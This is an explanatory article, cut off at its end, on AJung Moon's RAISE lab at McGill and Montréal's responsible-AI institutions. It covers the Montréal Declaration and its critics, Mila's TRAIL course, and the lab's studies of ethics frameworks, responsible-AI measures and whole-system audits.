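# AJung Moon and McGill's RAISE Lab in Montréal's Responsible AI Community

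## AJung Moon's lab, the Montréal Declaration and the institutions around them

AJung Moon is an experimental roboticist and an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at McGill University in Montréal. She directs McGill's Responsible Autonomy and Intelligent System Ethics (RAISE) lab and is a member of Mila, the Québec AI institute. Her field is responsible AI, research and practice meant to make the people who build and deploy AI systems anticipate, reduce and answer for harm. Montréal is notable in that field for the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a voluntary statement of ten principles that the Université de Montréal unveiled in December 2018.

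### Moon and the RAISE lab

Moon studies how robots and AI systems influence the way people move, behave and make decisions. Before coming to McGill, she worked with colleagues on robots that hesitate when a person reaches for the same object, and on how a robot's gaze affects when a person takes an object from it. The gaze study won a best-paper award at a 2014 conference on human-robot interaction. Her interests also include care robots, autonomous cars and lethal autonomous weapons, where the stakes are much higher.

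The RAISE lab combines collaborative robotics with AI ethics. Its members ask what responsible design means for engineers. Their stated aim is to give technology developers practical tools and to help policymakers and business leaders make informed decisions about intelligent systems. This practical focus matters because a common complaint about documents like the Declaration is that engineers cannot do much with them.

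Moon had worked on such questions for years in British Columbia, where she completed a doctorate at the University of British Columbia in 2017. She founded and formerly directed the Open Roboethics Institute (ORI), an international think tank. According to Stemettes' *Meet Dr AJung Moon* (2022), ORI leads open discussions about questions such as which decisions people are comfortable delegating to robots. In 2015 she was lead researcher on its report about the ethics and governance of lethal autonomous weapons. She also ran Generation R, a consultancy that assessed the ethics of predictive algorithms for businesses. Her publication list includes Generation R's July 2017 ethics audit for the BC Safety Authority, a safety regulator, completed some months before the Declaration process began in Montréal. Before joining McGill, she was also senior adviser to the UN Secretary-General's High-level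 Panel on Digital Cooperation. The panel's members included the economist Jean Tirole and the chief executive of Oxfam GB, and a small secretariat supported its deliberations, according to the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*.

McGill University's *ECE Welcomes Two New Assistant Professors* (2019) announced Moon's appointment on 5 August 2019, eight months after the final Declaration was released. Moon's name does not appear among the Declaration's scientific team or the experts they consulted. Of McGill's faculty, the computer scientist Joëlle Pineau was on the scientific team, and the law professor Daniel Weinstock was one of the experts. Any link between the RAISE lab and the Declaration must therefore come from what Moon and the lab did with the text afterwards.

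### Mila, IVADO and Obvia

Three Québec organisations often appear in connection with the Declaration, and they have different roles. Mila is one of Canada's three national AI research institutes, alongside Amii and the Vector Institute, and its researchers hold posts at several universities. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds AI chairs at the three institutes, giving each chairholder five years of dedicated money (CIFAR, 2025).

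IVADO is a consortium that funds and coordinates AI research across universities. Since 2016 it has helped Québec universities recruit professors. A new cohort of more than 40 people will be spread across five partner institutions, including Université de Montréal and Polytechnique Montréal, according to IVADO's *Professors shaping the future of artificial intelligence in Canada* (2025). The money comes from a federal research fund.

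Obvia, the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technology, is a network of more than 290 researchers from the social sciences and humanities, science and engineering, and health, according to Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux's *Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (2021).

In practice the three overlap with one another and with the group that wrote the Declaration. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was scientific director of both Mila and IVADO when he helped write it. Lyse Langlois, another member of its scientific team, has run Obvia since 2018. Mila and IVADO later signed the Declaration, but given who wrote it, their signatures are weak evidence that it persuaded outsiders.

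### How the Declaration was made

The Université de Montréal launched the Montréal Declaration process on 3 November 2017, at the end of a conference at the city's Palais des congrès. The organisers started with a draft in which experts in ethics, law, public policy and AI proposed seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. More than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders then discussed the draft in 15 deliberation workshops over three months, according to the Declaration's website. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the Université de Montréal philosopher who led the drafting, has instead cited more than 20 events over eight months, including some in Paris and Brussels. His count includes public events and seminars as well as workshops, which may explain the difference.

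Each workshop opened with an introduction to AI and its ethics. Participants then split into groups of five to eight, each with a facilitator, to discuss a fictional scenario set in 2025. The scenarios covered education, health, smart cities, justice and work. In one, an elderly woman named Soline lives at home with the help of a robot, Vigilo, that tracks her dementia, prepares her pills and talks with her. Her family can look at every interaction. The group wondered whether handing her care to a robot relieves the family and medical staff of responsibility, and whether Soline really wants her relatives to know everything. Each group then had to produce recommendations. The health proposal on the website is that research programmes should encourage open-source algorithms, to cut costs and increase transparency. This may well be sensible, but it doesn't answer either question about Soline.

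The university unveiled the final text on 4 December 2018 with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding body. In *Official launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Mila backed the text and invited all citizens to sign it.

The Declaration has three aims. Its authors wanted to develop an ethical framework for building and deploying AI, to guide the digital transition so that everyone benefits, and to open a national and international forum on AI that is fair, inclusive and ecologically sustainable. The seven values had become ten principles:

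- well-being, for all sentient beings
- autonomy, meaning people's control over their own lives
- privacy and intimacy
- solidarity between people and between generations
- democratic participation, including public scrutiny of AI systems
- equity
- diversity and inclusion, both in society and in the teams that build AI
- prudence, meaning that developers try to foresee harm and prevent it
- responsibility, which has to stay with human beings
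- sustainable development, in the environmental sense

Knowledge no longer has its own heading, and equity has replaced justice. Solidarity, inclusion, prudence and sustainability are new. Dilhac has said that the principles are not listed in order of importance, and that one can outweigh another depending on the case. For example, privacy may give way in medicine if using the data improves patients' health and the patients have consented.

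The ten headings contain 62 sub-principles, which vary widely in how specific they are. A developer could implement in an afternoon the sub-principle that a person using a chatbot should be able to tell easily whether it is a machine, but nobody could do the same for the one that AI development must help eliminate relationships of domination between groups.

### What one principle requires of a developer

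Under the Declaration's ninth principle, responsibility, AI must not lessen the responsibility of human beings when they have decisions to make. This would apply, for example, if a company sold a bank a system that recommends which loan applications to refuse.

Under the first sub-principle in the Montréal Declaration, only human beings can bear responsibility for a decision that stems from an AI recommendation. The bank therefore cannot tell a rejected applicant that the computer decided. Under the second, a human being must make the final decision when it affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, where time and circumstance permit, and that decision should be "free and informed". A loan is not an emergency, so the exception does not apply. The company has to include a step where a loan officer can overrule the system rather than only confirm its recommendation, and it has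 to show the officer enough of the reasons to make overruling a real option.

The third sub-principle reserves the decision to kill for humans, so it is not relevant to a bank. The fourth holds people responsible if they authorise an AI system to commit an offence or negligently let it commit one. Under the fifth, it is not reasonable to blame a system's developers for harm if the system has proved reliable and the customer used it as intended. Because this protection depends on reliability and intended use, a prudent company would test the system thoroughly and write down what it is for.

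So the principle does have consequences for design, but the text sets no error rate above which a system counts as unreliable and doesn't specify who should judge the proof. It also offers no help when an officer has two hundred files to finish by five o'clock and agrees with the machine every time.

### The objection that the principles are broad, voluntary and unenforced

The Declaration is not binding. Any person or organisation can sign it, and its list of signatories, *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, includes 306 organisations, among them McGill, Mila, IVADO and the City of Montréal. Raso (2024), in the law article *Responsible AI*, compares the Declaration with the regulated professions. Engineers and lawyers also work under broadly worded duties, but they are subject to licensing regimes, complaints processes and penalties imposed by officials, none of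 which the Declaration has.

The wording of the responsibility principle leaves signatories a lot of room for interpretation. For *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, Bretel (2023) contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations and carried out about ten interviews on how they apply the principle. One respondent held that designers should answer for every consequence of their algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with the fifth sub-principle. Engineers in the same organisation delegated responsibility to an ethicist. A software firm accepted responsibility for its product's results but thought its own share was small. Others talked about one-member-one-vote governance or teaching young people the golden rule. Respondents often understood "responsibility" as a synonym for ethics in general. If all of these count as applying the principle, it does not constrain signatories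 much, and the organisations willing to be interviewed may take it more seriously than the rest.

Antoine Congost of IVADO, who had worked on putting the Declaration into practice, gave a similar verdict at an industry day that Obvia organised in June 2024. According to the summary of his talk in the proceedings, *Action IA* (2024), few signatory organisations reported any change in their own structures, and some people found the principles too theoretical to apply. He also listed successes, including that signing helps an organisation's reputation and so helps it attract talent, funding and partners. But an organisation gets that benefit whether or not it changes anything.

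Dilhac argued in testimony to Parliament that a society must first establish ethical principles and then develop standards, regulations and legislation (openparliament.ca). On this view, the Declaration does not need to be binding, because its purpose is to guide the binding rules that come later. He compared it to the Declaration of Helsinki on medical research ethics, which is also non-binding. He also said the text is not a simple checklist, because hospitals and banks need different privacy rules and such details should be worked out for each sector.

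This is a fair reply to the charge of vagueness but a weaker one to the charge that nobody enforces the text, because it depends on the later steps happening and drawing on the Declaration. There are some signs of uptake. Raso grants that the office of Québec's chief scientist has promoted the text and relied on it, and Congost credited the Declaration's scientific team with contributions to standards work at the OECD and UNESCO. The Gouvernement du Québec has its own statement of principles for public bodies that use AI, but its similarity to the Declaration does not show that one came from the other.

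Marchildon and colleagues took a more practical approach. An organisation had commissioned Obvia to develop a tool related to the Declaration, and the resulting guide turns the ten principles into 41 questions for the people who design, operate and manage AI systems. A team answers each question on a scale from "a lot" to "no", with options for "don't know" and "not applicable", and writes down how it would improve. The three questions on responsibility are whether humans make or validate the final decisions, whether humans are responsible for them, and whether the team has a procedure for tracking the system's different parts in case of problems or legal action. The loan company could answer all three in a morning, and the last gives it a concrete task that the Declaration's responsibility principle does not mention. But the guide has no pass mark and no outside review, so a team can complete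 it by answering "no" to every question. Guides like this are one type of AI ethics framework, and the RAISE lab has tried out such frameworks at a startup.

At least one company, the Montréal start-up EmoScienS, traces particular design choices to the Declaration. It makes software that reads users' facial expressions while they sit at a screen. Its team worked from the principles early in the design and decided to store no images, to show each user's data only to that user, and to leave users in control of the tool at all times. This account is not neutral, since it comes from the company's co-founder, Pierrich Plusquellec, who is also Obvia's scientific director for collaboration with industry. But it does suggest that broad principles can affect a product when the people building it already want them to.

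More detailed guidance would not meet Raso's second objection. She argues that the Declaration treats artificial intelligence as separate from human intelligence, whereas software, staff and institution together produce a decision in a government office. She also argues that it places the harms of AI in the future and so draws attention away from systems that are already hurting people. The workshops' stories about 2025 fit that description rather well. Raso also notes that the drafting team had no specialists in race and disability studies or in science and technology studies, fields with a long record of criticising technology.

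The year of the scenarios has passed without a new edition of the Montréal Declaration. As of August 2026, the Declaration's *News about the declaration* listed no revised text, and the newest item on its home page, from December 2023, announced $13,276 for a project on access to AI for people with disabilities. Bretel had concluded in 2023 that the concepts needed no update, even for generative AI, though the recommendations might. Dilhac was one of the study's supervisors. The clearest sign of new activity since then is Obvia's October 2025 English translation of its reflection guide, four years after the French original.

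## Moon's posts and teaching in Montréal

Moon's posts and her teaching are the easiest to document of her ties to Montréal's responsible AI institutions. A post shows that an institution has admitted or funded her, but not that she has changed how people there work.

### Mila and the CIFAR chair

Moon is a core academic member of Mila, where every student has a supervisor affiliated with the institute. Applicants name up to three core or associate members they would like to work with, regardless of university, according to Mila's *Supervision Requests*. They must also apply separately to the professor's university, where they will study, so a student who wants to work with Moon has to get into McGill. Her current group consists of two master's students and two doctoral students at McGill and a postdoctoral researcher at the Université de Montréal, according to *AJung Moon*, her profile on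 Mila's website.

She also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, which CIFAR says is meant to fund her research and help her train students. Every chairholder belongs to one of the national institutes, so Moon's chair and her membership of Mila are not independent evidence of her standing.

It is unclear when Moon's Canada CIFAR AI Chair began. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* announced it on 20 November 2026 as one of six new chairs, another of which went to David Meger, a McGill roboticist. The date of the notice is a poor guide to when the appointments were made, because the notice also reports the renewal of the linguist Timothy O'Donnell's chair, which CIFAR had made public on 21 May. In that earlier announcement, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, Davidson (2026) names 42 new and renewed chairholders,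 including O'Donnell but not Moon.

Her appointment probably belongs to a later round. HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026) reported on 16 October that CIFAR had created six chairs, one of them for Portelance, an assistant professor at that business school. The number matches McGill's, though HEC Montréal mentions only its own professor. But Mila was already giving Moon the title on its French profile in April 2026, after listing no chair for her in October 2025. CIFAR's own list of chairholders still did not include her in July 2026. Perhaps Mila updated its website once CIFAR had approved the appointment, and the public announcement came months later. Moon probably got the chair some time after October 2025, but these sources don't establish exactly when.

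The chair is good evidence that people outside McGill think her research is worth funding for several years. It will become less exclusive. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* (2026) reported in June that the federal government plans to increase the number of chairs from 143 to nearly 200.

According to McGill, aviation and car making have established ways to evaluate safety, but AI and robotics have no widely adopted method for testing an entire system before deployment. Moon's team develops frameworks, tools and evaluation methods to fill that gap. McGill's notice about her calls the RAISE lab "globally recognized" for this work, though universities write such notices to celebrate their own professors. The notice also mentions two parts of her policy work, her past membership of the federal Advisory Council on AI and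 her current IVADO-funded project on regulation.

### Obvia and the retail school

Moon is an associate member of Obvia. Regular members must hold a doctorate and a post at a college or university, according to Obvia's *Become a member*. They must also contribute to Obvia's work, for example through funded projects, publications or student supervision, and plan to take part in its seminars, committees and juries. Obvia offers members access to funding opportunities and a wider network. An associate member's duties may be lighter, so Moon's title alone is not a reason to think that she sits on any of Obvia's committees or has shaped its positions.

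Her other associate membership is within McGill, at the Bensadoun School of Retail Management. Shops are one of the places where the public is likely to meet a robot, and Moon's team has run an experiment outside the laboratory on whether customers think less of artisanal food when they see a robot handle it. McGill University's *Professors & Researchers* lists four associate members of the school, all from other parts of the university, and three of them are electrical and computer engineers. One of the three is James Clark, co-director of the school's Retail Innovation Lab. He worked with Moon on an IVADO-funded retail project, so the post reflects actual collaboration, though mostly between McGill colleagues.

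### TRAIL, Mila's training for researchers

As a member of Mila, Moon has also taught other researchers there. Mila designed the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Learning (TRAIL) certificate for its own machine learning researchers. It consists of 12 hours of live teaching, and only students and researchers affiliated with the institute can enrol, according to Mila's *TRAIL*.

The first of the course's three modules introduces responsible AI and AI ethics, and participants practise recognising and discussing moral dilemmas. The second covers planning a research project, with tools for identifying and reducing risks at each stage of an AI system's life. In the third, participants practise impact assessments and responsible design, and learn to write impact statements, which are short accounts of how research might affect people. Writing these statements is presumably harder for Mila's theorists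 than for applied researchers building, for example, a hospital system, because someone proving a result about optimisation may have no idea who will use it.

Moon is one of seven past instructors of TRAIL. The others include Shalaleh Rismani, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill who has worked on RAISE lab projects since 2020; the McGill computer scientists Golnoosh Farnadi and David Rolnick; and Rose Landry, who manages AI governance at Mila. McGill also credits Moon with a "key role" in shaping TRAIL. That is plausible for someone who taught it, but Mila credits its expert educators and researchers as a group, so the evidence about how much of the course she designed is weaker than the evidence that she taught it.

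Mila has certified 120 researchers since 2023. Of the participants, 93% would recommend the course to a peer (100% in the last two cohorts), and 74% said it significantly influenced their approach to machine learning research.

These ratings are good, but they do not establish that anyone's research practice changed. Mila does not say how many people answered. If all 120 did, 74% is about 89 researchers, but if only 50 did, it is 37. People who enjoyed a course may also be more willing to fill in its survey, and participants who have just spent 12 hours on responsible research know which answer reflects well on them. The word "approach" is also vague. A researcher could honestly answer yes if the course led them to abandon a dataset, add a paragraph to a paper, or just think about ethics more often for a week or two.

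Even if every answer is accurate, there is no comparison group to show whether the course caused the changes. Researchers who choose a course like this may already be changing how they work, and might have done so without it. The recommendation figure is even weaker evidence of impact. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% would recommend TRAIL without reporting that it had significantly influenced them. People recommend courses for many reasons; one master's student, for example, praised the group workshops as a chance to socialise.

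A better test would be to collect project plans from participants before the course and again a year later, along with plans from similar researchers still waiting for a place. Reviewers who did not know who had taken the course could check whether the plans identified more risks and whether the researchers had changed anything in response. This would be a fair amount of work for a 12-hour course, but it would measure what the researchers did.

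Mila is also preparing a free guide with TRAIL's content and facilitation notes so that educators elsewhere can teach the course.

### The claim about Mila's ethics assessments

Moon may have a more important link to Mila than her membership. According to *AJung Moon*, a biography from BRIAS, a research institute in Brussels, her team's work has been used around the world, from "contributing to the AI ethics assessment process" at Mila to student projects on robot ethics in Bangladesh. If so, Mila used her team's work to help decide how to examine the ethics of AI projects.

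But this is one phrase in a biography, and academics often supply such texts themselves. It doesn't specify which piece of work Mila used, whether Moon's team advised on the process or designed part of it, or whether the assessments changed any project. The biography also lists Moon as an assistant professor, so the contribution probably came before her promotion to associate professor and may not describe what Mila does now. The claim is believable because the RAISE lab has studied this kind of assessment for years, but it should be attributed to BRIAS until someone can identify the process and which part of it came from the lab.

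### Courses for McGill engineers

At McGill, Moon has taught the ethics of AI as an engineering subject, with exams and worked examples. She offered her course, ECSE 557, in the winters of 2022 and 2023. It is for undergraduates who know some programming and probability and who have taken, or are taking, a machine learning course. The 13-week syllabus starts with theories of ethics, moves on to data, fairness and privacy, and ends with care robots, autonomous weapons and the economics of automation. Moon describes the list of topics as rough and likely to change with students' interests.

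The tutorials show what she means by making ethics practical. In one, students work through examples of k-anonymity, a standard test of whether a dataset protects the people in it. A table of patients passes if at least k patients share each combination of identifying details in the table, such as age band and postcode. Suppose five patients share an age band and postcode. A neighbour who knows both details for one patient can't tell which of the five records is theirs, so the group passes for k = 5. But if all five have the same diagnosis, the neighbour learns it anyway. Students also study l-diversity, which requires each group to contain at least l different values of the sensitive detail. This group has only one diagnosis, so it fails for l = 2.

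The principle that AI should respect privacy does not include instructions to check either number. The course also goes beyond arithmetic. The seventh week includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, as when a loan officer has the power to overrule the system but never does. The eighth week covers methods of ethical analysis, including how to identify the people a system will affect and how to document a dataset.

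Moon's graduate-style colloquium on responsible AI, ECSE 681, is closer to professional training. In winter 2025, students could audit an AI system of their choice, examining it against stated expectations. They acted as third-party auditors of an AI company and had to deliver a report and a presentation. According to Moon's *ECSE681*, the final project counted for 40% of the mark, in-class activities and presentations for another 40%, and a short paper and a small risk assessment for the rest. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to train practitioners, because auditors also have to explain the problems they find to people who may not want to hear about them.

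Moon also planned for some sessions to coincide with seminars open to local AI stakeholders, and encouraged students to build a public portfolio from their work. The colloquium could have connected McGill students with the wider Montréal community, but the syllabus doesn't show who attended.

### School students and job skills

Moon and her colleagues have also taught robot ethics to high school students in Montréal. Their workshop used everyday social dilemmas to show how a choice about a robot's behaviour can also be an ethical choice, and it required no advanced technical knowledge. *Roboethics for Everyone*, which Mila lists among Moon's publications, reports in its abstract that the workshop fostered critical thinking. The people who observed this had also designed and taught the workshop, so the finding has a similar weakness to the TRAIL survey. It's reasonable evidence that teenagers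 can follow the material, but weaker evidence that they reason differently afterwards.

The lab's other educational project in the city, which ran from January 2020 to December 2021, aimed to describe the skills that AI jobs require. Moon and Rismani were among the investigators. Ivan Ivanov was the principal applicant, and the team also included Sandi Mark and the machine learning researchers Laurent Charlin and Hugo Larochelle. The Pôle montréalais d'enseignement supérieur en intelligence artificielle, a Montréal higher-education hub for AI, funded the project.

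The team set out to build a bilingual "competency ontology", a structured vocabulary in which each skill has one entry, however it is worded. For example, if an employer asks for "apprentissage automatique" and a college teaches "machine learning", the two should share an entry. According to the RAISE lab, the method was to run machine learning algorithms over job postings from Montréal AI companies and course frameworks from local colleges and universities. Colleges could then see which skills employers wanted but no course covered, and close the gap faster.

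This is solid evidence of collaboration, with named investigators, a funder and dates, but it may not be evidence about responsible AI. Matching courses more closely to job postings gives employers more of what they already ask for, so if the postings don't mention ethics, the ontology won't reveal a gap in ethics.

### The lab's links to the Declaration

The documented links between Moon's lab and the Montréal Declaration are slight. One is that Moon teaches it. In the second week of ECSE 557, the Declaration comes up in a lecture on values and human rights, alongside the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The next lecture is about identifying and prioritising values, and a tutorial follows with worked examples. That is a sensible sequence, because an engineer who wants to apply the Declaration has to decide what to do when two of its principles conflict. Including the text shows that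 Moon thought engineers should know about it. It doesn't show that she agrees with it, any more than the lecture on Asimov's laws of robotics shows that she agrees with those. (She teaches why they don't work.)

The other link is an entry for McGill University on the Montreal Declaration's list of signatory organisations. It names Jimin Rhim, a postdoctoral researcher who worked with Moon on the RAISE lab's study of telepresence robots, which are video screens on wheels that a remote user drives around. The entry reads as if one researcher had filled in a form meant for institutions, since it gives the mission as "AI ethics researcher" and the type of organisation as "Other".

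The list also features "Université McGill" among its prominent signatories, but it is unclear whether this is the same signature or a separate decision by the university. The entry with Rhim's name does not mention the RAISE lab or Moon, so it is not evidence that the lab signed as a body. Neither a signature nor a lecture topic shows that Moon helped write the text.

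## Research with Montréal partners

Jimin Rhim, the researcher named in McGill's entry on the Declaration's list of signatories, also worked on the RAISE lab's most detailed study of a Montréal company. In *No such thing as one‑size‑fits‑all in AI ethics frameworks*, Qiang, Rhim and Moon (2023) applied four AI ethics frameworks to the same product. An AI ethics framework is a checklist, questionnaire or step-by-step process for finding and managing the ethical risks of an AI system. More than 200 had already been published, with little evidence about which ones helped.

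### Four frameworks at one startup

The client was a startup with about 25 employees whose software, then still in clinical trials, helps doctors choose treatments for major depression. Patients regularly answer questionnaires on their phones about their feelings and activities. A model uses the answers to estimate the probability of recovery with each treatment, and the doctor makes the final choice. The RAISE lab began the project in May 2020, before chatbots were in wide use.

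The researchers started from an existing list of 106 tools and frameworks and kept the 38 with clear instructions that an outsider could follow while a product was still in development. Two of them applied these criteria independently, with only moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.545, where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means complete agreement). Another pair of researchers might well have selected a different set of tools.

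The criteria excluded statements of high-level values, so the study did not test the Montréal Declaration. The paper mentions the Declaration only to describe the setting, a city where people around a startup are likely to know something about AI ethics. Obvia's guide to the Declaration came out in 2021, too late to be included in the list of 106 entries.

From the 38, the authors picked four that differed widely in format and effort:

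| Framework | Publisher | Format | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight into AI Ethics Toolkit | Open Roboethics Institute | 11 steps, including interviews | 20 hours | Profiles of the people affected, conflicts between their values, a plan of action |
| Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | European Commission's expert group | 60-question checklist | 9 hours | Mostly yes-or-no answers |
| Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit | San Francisco's data science team | Worksheet with open questions | 4 hours | Risk levels in six areas |
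| Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Government of Canada | Online questionnaire | 1.5 hours | Scores and an impact level |

All four frameworks were applied to the same evidence, which came from company documents and interviews with 12 people, six from the company and six members of the public who stood in for patients. One researcher with a limited technical background then completed every framework, with guidance from a colleague who knew the field. What the researcher learned along the way presumably made the last framework quicker to complete, so the hours are only a rough guide to how long each one takes.

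Following ORI's toolkit, the researchers asked about people's goals and values, then looked for conflicts between groups. One conflict stood out when they discussed the results with the client. The European guidelines call for explanations of the system's choices that all users can understand. The client thought this was wrong for patients, because someone who saw the full list of recommendations might stop trusting the doctor or illegally obtain a different drug. When the company had wanted to explain its algorithm during a trial, regulators had also objected that this would interfere with a double-blind study, and the company put the legal requirements first.

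The European checklist worked well for confirming technical safeguards such as encryption, but it also includes a question about whether the developer has ensured that the system's social impacts are "well understood". The authors felt that simply answering yes to that question misses the point of an ethics assessment. San Francisco's worksheet combined open questions with risk ratings, but two assessors could easily rate the same system differently. Canada's questionnaire was quick and tied directly to federal rules, but it covers fewer ethical principles than the other three, and the authors could not tell why some answers earned more points than others.

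The startup's chief science officer and director of research had three weeks to read the reports and then discussed them for an hour. The researchers had hidden the frameworks' names. The client liked San Francisco's ratings, which resembled the quality management system that makers of medical technology have to maintain, and considered checklists less subjective in general. But the client also saw a use for open-ended guides early in development, when a team doesn't yet know what its problems are. Checklists could track those problems later. The researchers agreed, and added that many startups could not afford to do both without help from investors or incubators.

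The client also said that the results reflected discussions the company had already had. One of the two complained that vague statements were rarely useful, since the company had either thought of the issue before or could do nothing with it. This is a rather discouraging result for 35 hours of work, but it may be due more to this client, which had already published a report on its ethical standards, than to the frameworks. A company that had never thought about ethics might have learned more.

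The study has other limits. It covers one company, and the authors judged the frameworks partly by their own experience as auditors. They did not examine the algorithm or its data, so they could not check whether any framework had missed a serious fault. Healthy adults stood in for patients. Moon also had a stake in the 20-hour toolkit, which came from ORI and grew out of her 2017 audit in British Columbia, and her publication list includes a healthcare version from 2020. Hiding the names protected against bias in the client but not in the researchers. The authors called that toolkit the most accessible of the four but also reported that it was the slowest and that its results were hard to measure, so there is no sign that they judged it leniently.

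### What researchers measure

The client's wish for specific results raises the harder question of whether anyone can measure how ethical an AI system is. Rismani and Moon discussed this question at the Montreal AI Symposium in 2020. Their later paper with colleagues, *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis et al., 2025), collects 791 measures from 257 computing papers published between 2011 and 2023 and sorts them under 11 ethical principles.

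Shalaleh Rismani, Leah Davis, Bonam Mingole, Negar Rostamzadeh, Renee Shelby and AJung Moon wrote the paper. They are affiliated with McGill, Pennsylvania State University and Google Research, including Google's Montréal office. Google, a major AI developer, was a partner in the research and has an interest in how regulators evaluate AI, though nothing in the results looks favourable to the company.

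The same team, without Mingole, analysed the collection in a companion paper, *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025). They borrowed their approach from safety engineering, where a measurement is useful if it warns people before harm occurs. Suppose the bank's loan software recommends approving 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. Demographic parity, a common fairness measure, compares those two rates, and here the gap is 15 percentage points. Someone then has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. If 15 points is too large, the unequal recommendations are a hazard, and the harm occurs when people who should have had loans do not get them.

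Many of the 791 measures come without guidance on that decision, so a bank could calculate the gap correctly every month and still not know when to stop using the system. The Declaration's responsibility principle omits similar guidance.

About 90% of the measures concern just four principles: fairness (367), transparency (167), privacy (112) and trust (84). The other seven principles share 79. Some measures count under more than one principle. More of the measures assess the model (57%) or its output (43%) than how people interact with that output (25%). This is a problem because a good model can still do harm in use. For example, no test of the model would reveal that a loan officer approves its recommendations without reading them.

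These counts cover published measures, so they don't show which ones companies use. Rismani and colleagues mainly searched two computing databases for papers up to August 2023, so they will have missed measures from law or medicine and anything newer. They also left out robots and other physical systems, a notable omission for a roboticist's lab. Assigning a measure to a hazard or a harm takes judgement, and while two researchers independently coded the first 100, the lead author coded most of the rest.

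### The measures and the Declaration's principles

The 11 principles come from a 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines around the world, not from Montréal. Comparing them with the Declaration's ten roughly shows where someone testing a system against the Declaration would find help. The pairings below are an editorial comparison based on the principles' names and general meaning, not a finding of either paper.

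| Declaration | Closest principle in the dataset | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Fairness | 367 |
| Privacy and intimacy | Privacy | 112 |
| Democratic participation | Transparency, in part | 167 |
| Diversity and inclusion | Fairness, in part | Included in the 367 |
| Well-being | Beneficence | Few |
| Autonomy | Freedom and autonomy | Few |
| Solidarity | Solidarity | Few |
| Prudence | Non-maleficence | Few |
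| Responsibility | Responsibility | Few |
| Sustainable development | Sustainability | Few |

The six principles marked "few" share the remaining 79 measures with dignity, which, like trust, has no heading of its own in the Declaration. A Montréal developer therefore has hundreds of measures to choose from when testing for equity, but very few for solidarity.

A measure and a principle can share a name but cover different things. All the solidarity measures in the dataset assess how users interact with a system's output, whereas the Declaration's principle is about solidarity between people and between generations. It's hard to see how a study of individual users could test that. Transparency is also an imperfect match, because a company can explain its system clearly without giving the public any say over it.

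A low count is not always a fault, though. For responsibility, an inspector can watch the loan office work and see whether a human really makes the final decision, so a score might add nothing. The shortage matters more for prudence, because developers who want to foresee harm need a way to tell how likely it is.

### Audits of whole systems

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for audits that examine how the parts of a system work together, not just the model or its output. Davis and Moon are at McGill, and Dominic Martin is at the Université du Québec à Montréal, so the paper is solid evidence of collaboration between two Montréal universities.

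The paper models its approach on aviation, where auditors have checked how components fit together since the 1960s. It opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter the resulting errors. Testing each part separately would not have been enough to reveal this combination of problems.

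The authors screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that met their criteria. They distinguish three places where an AI system's connections can fail, and a hospital could have all of them:

- between components, as when patient records pick up formatting errors on their way into a diagnostic model
- between a system and its surroundings, as when physicians misread the model's advice while deciding whom to treat first
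- between AI systems, as when a commercial language model summarises patient records and a second system uses the summaries to predict risk

The last kind has become more important because so many companies now build products on another company's foundation model, a large, general AI model. The company that builds the product may be held responsible for a failure it had little power to prevent. Belo, an Argentine financial startup, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and its only recourse was a Google Form. Yet fewer than a third of the 58 documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, and the companies at either end of the supply chain rarely worked together on an audit.

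The audits in the collection assess 33 different qualities, most often technical performance. Only three are specific to integration: compatibility (whether connected parts work together), completeness (whether anything necessary is missing) and oversight (whether it is clear who has the authority to decide). Each appears in about a tenth of the documents or fewer. Some audits described as covering a system test a model instead. An audit of melanoma classification systems, for example, relied on measures such as sensitivity, the share of real cases that a model detects.

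Davis and colleagues then compare the collection with aviation audits, which require independent auditors, a recognised standard and tests of the whole system. They had selected documents that address whole systems, so the collection can be meaningfully tested only against the other two requirements. Most of the audits have no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that these exercises are closer to evaluations than to formal audits.

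That description seems right, but the comparison is slightly harsh. Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose or discuss a method without applying an existing one, and someone proposing a method may reasonably leave the choice of auditor to whoever uses it. The review also leaves out the technical standards published by ISO and IEEE, two international standards bodies, partly for lack of access. The search ended in November 2024. The review is therefore good evidence about the research literature up to that date, but weaker evidence about what professional auditors do now.

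### Proof without access

Auditors often can't see enough of a system to examine it properly because companies limit access, citing trade secrets, privacy and security. Davis and colleagues find these reasons unconvincing. They point out that auditors of medical devices and corporate IT routinely get full access, even though those industries also have secrets.

Other researchers accept the restriction and try to work around it with cryptography. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes building zero-knowledge proofs into the development and operation of AI systems. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The loan company could, in principle, prove that its model reached 95% accuracy on a test without handing over the model or the test data.

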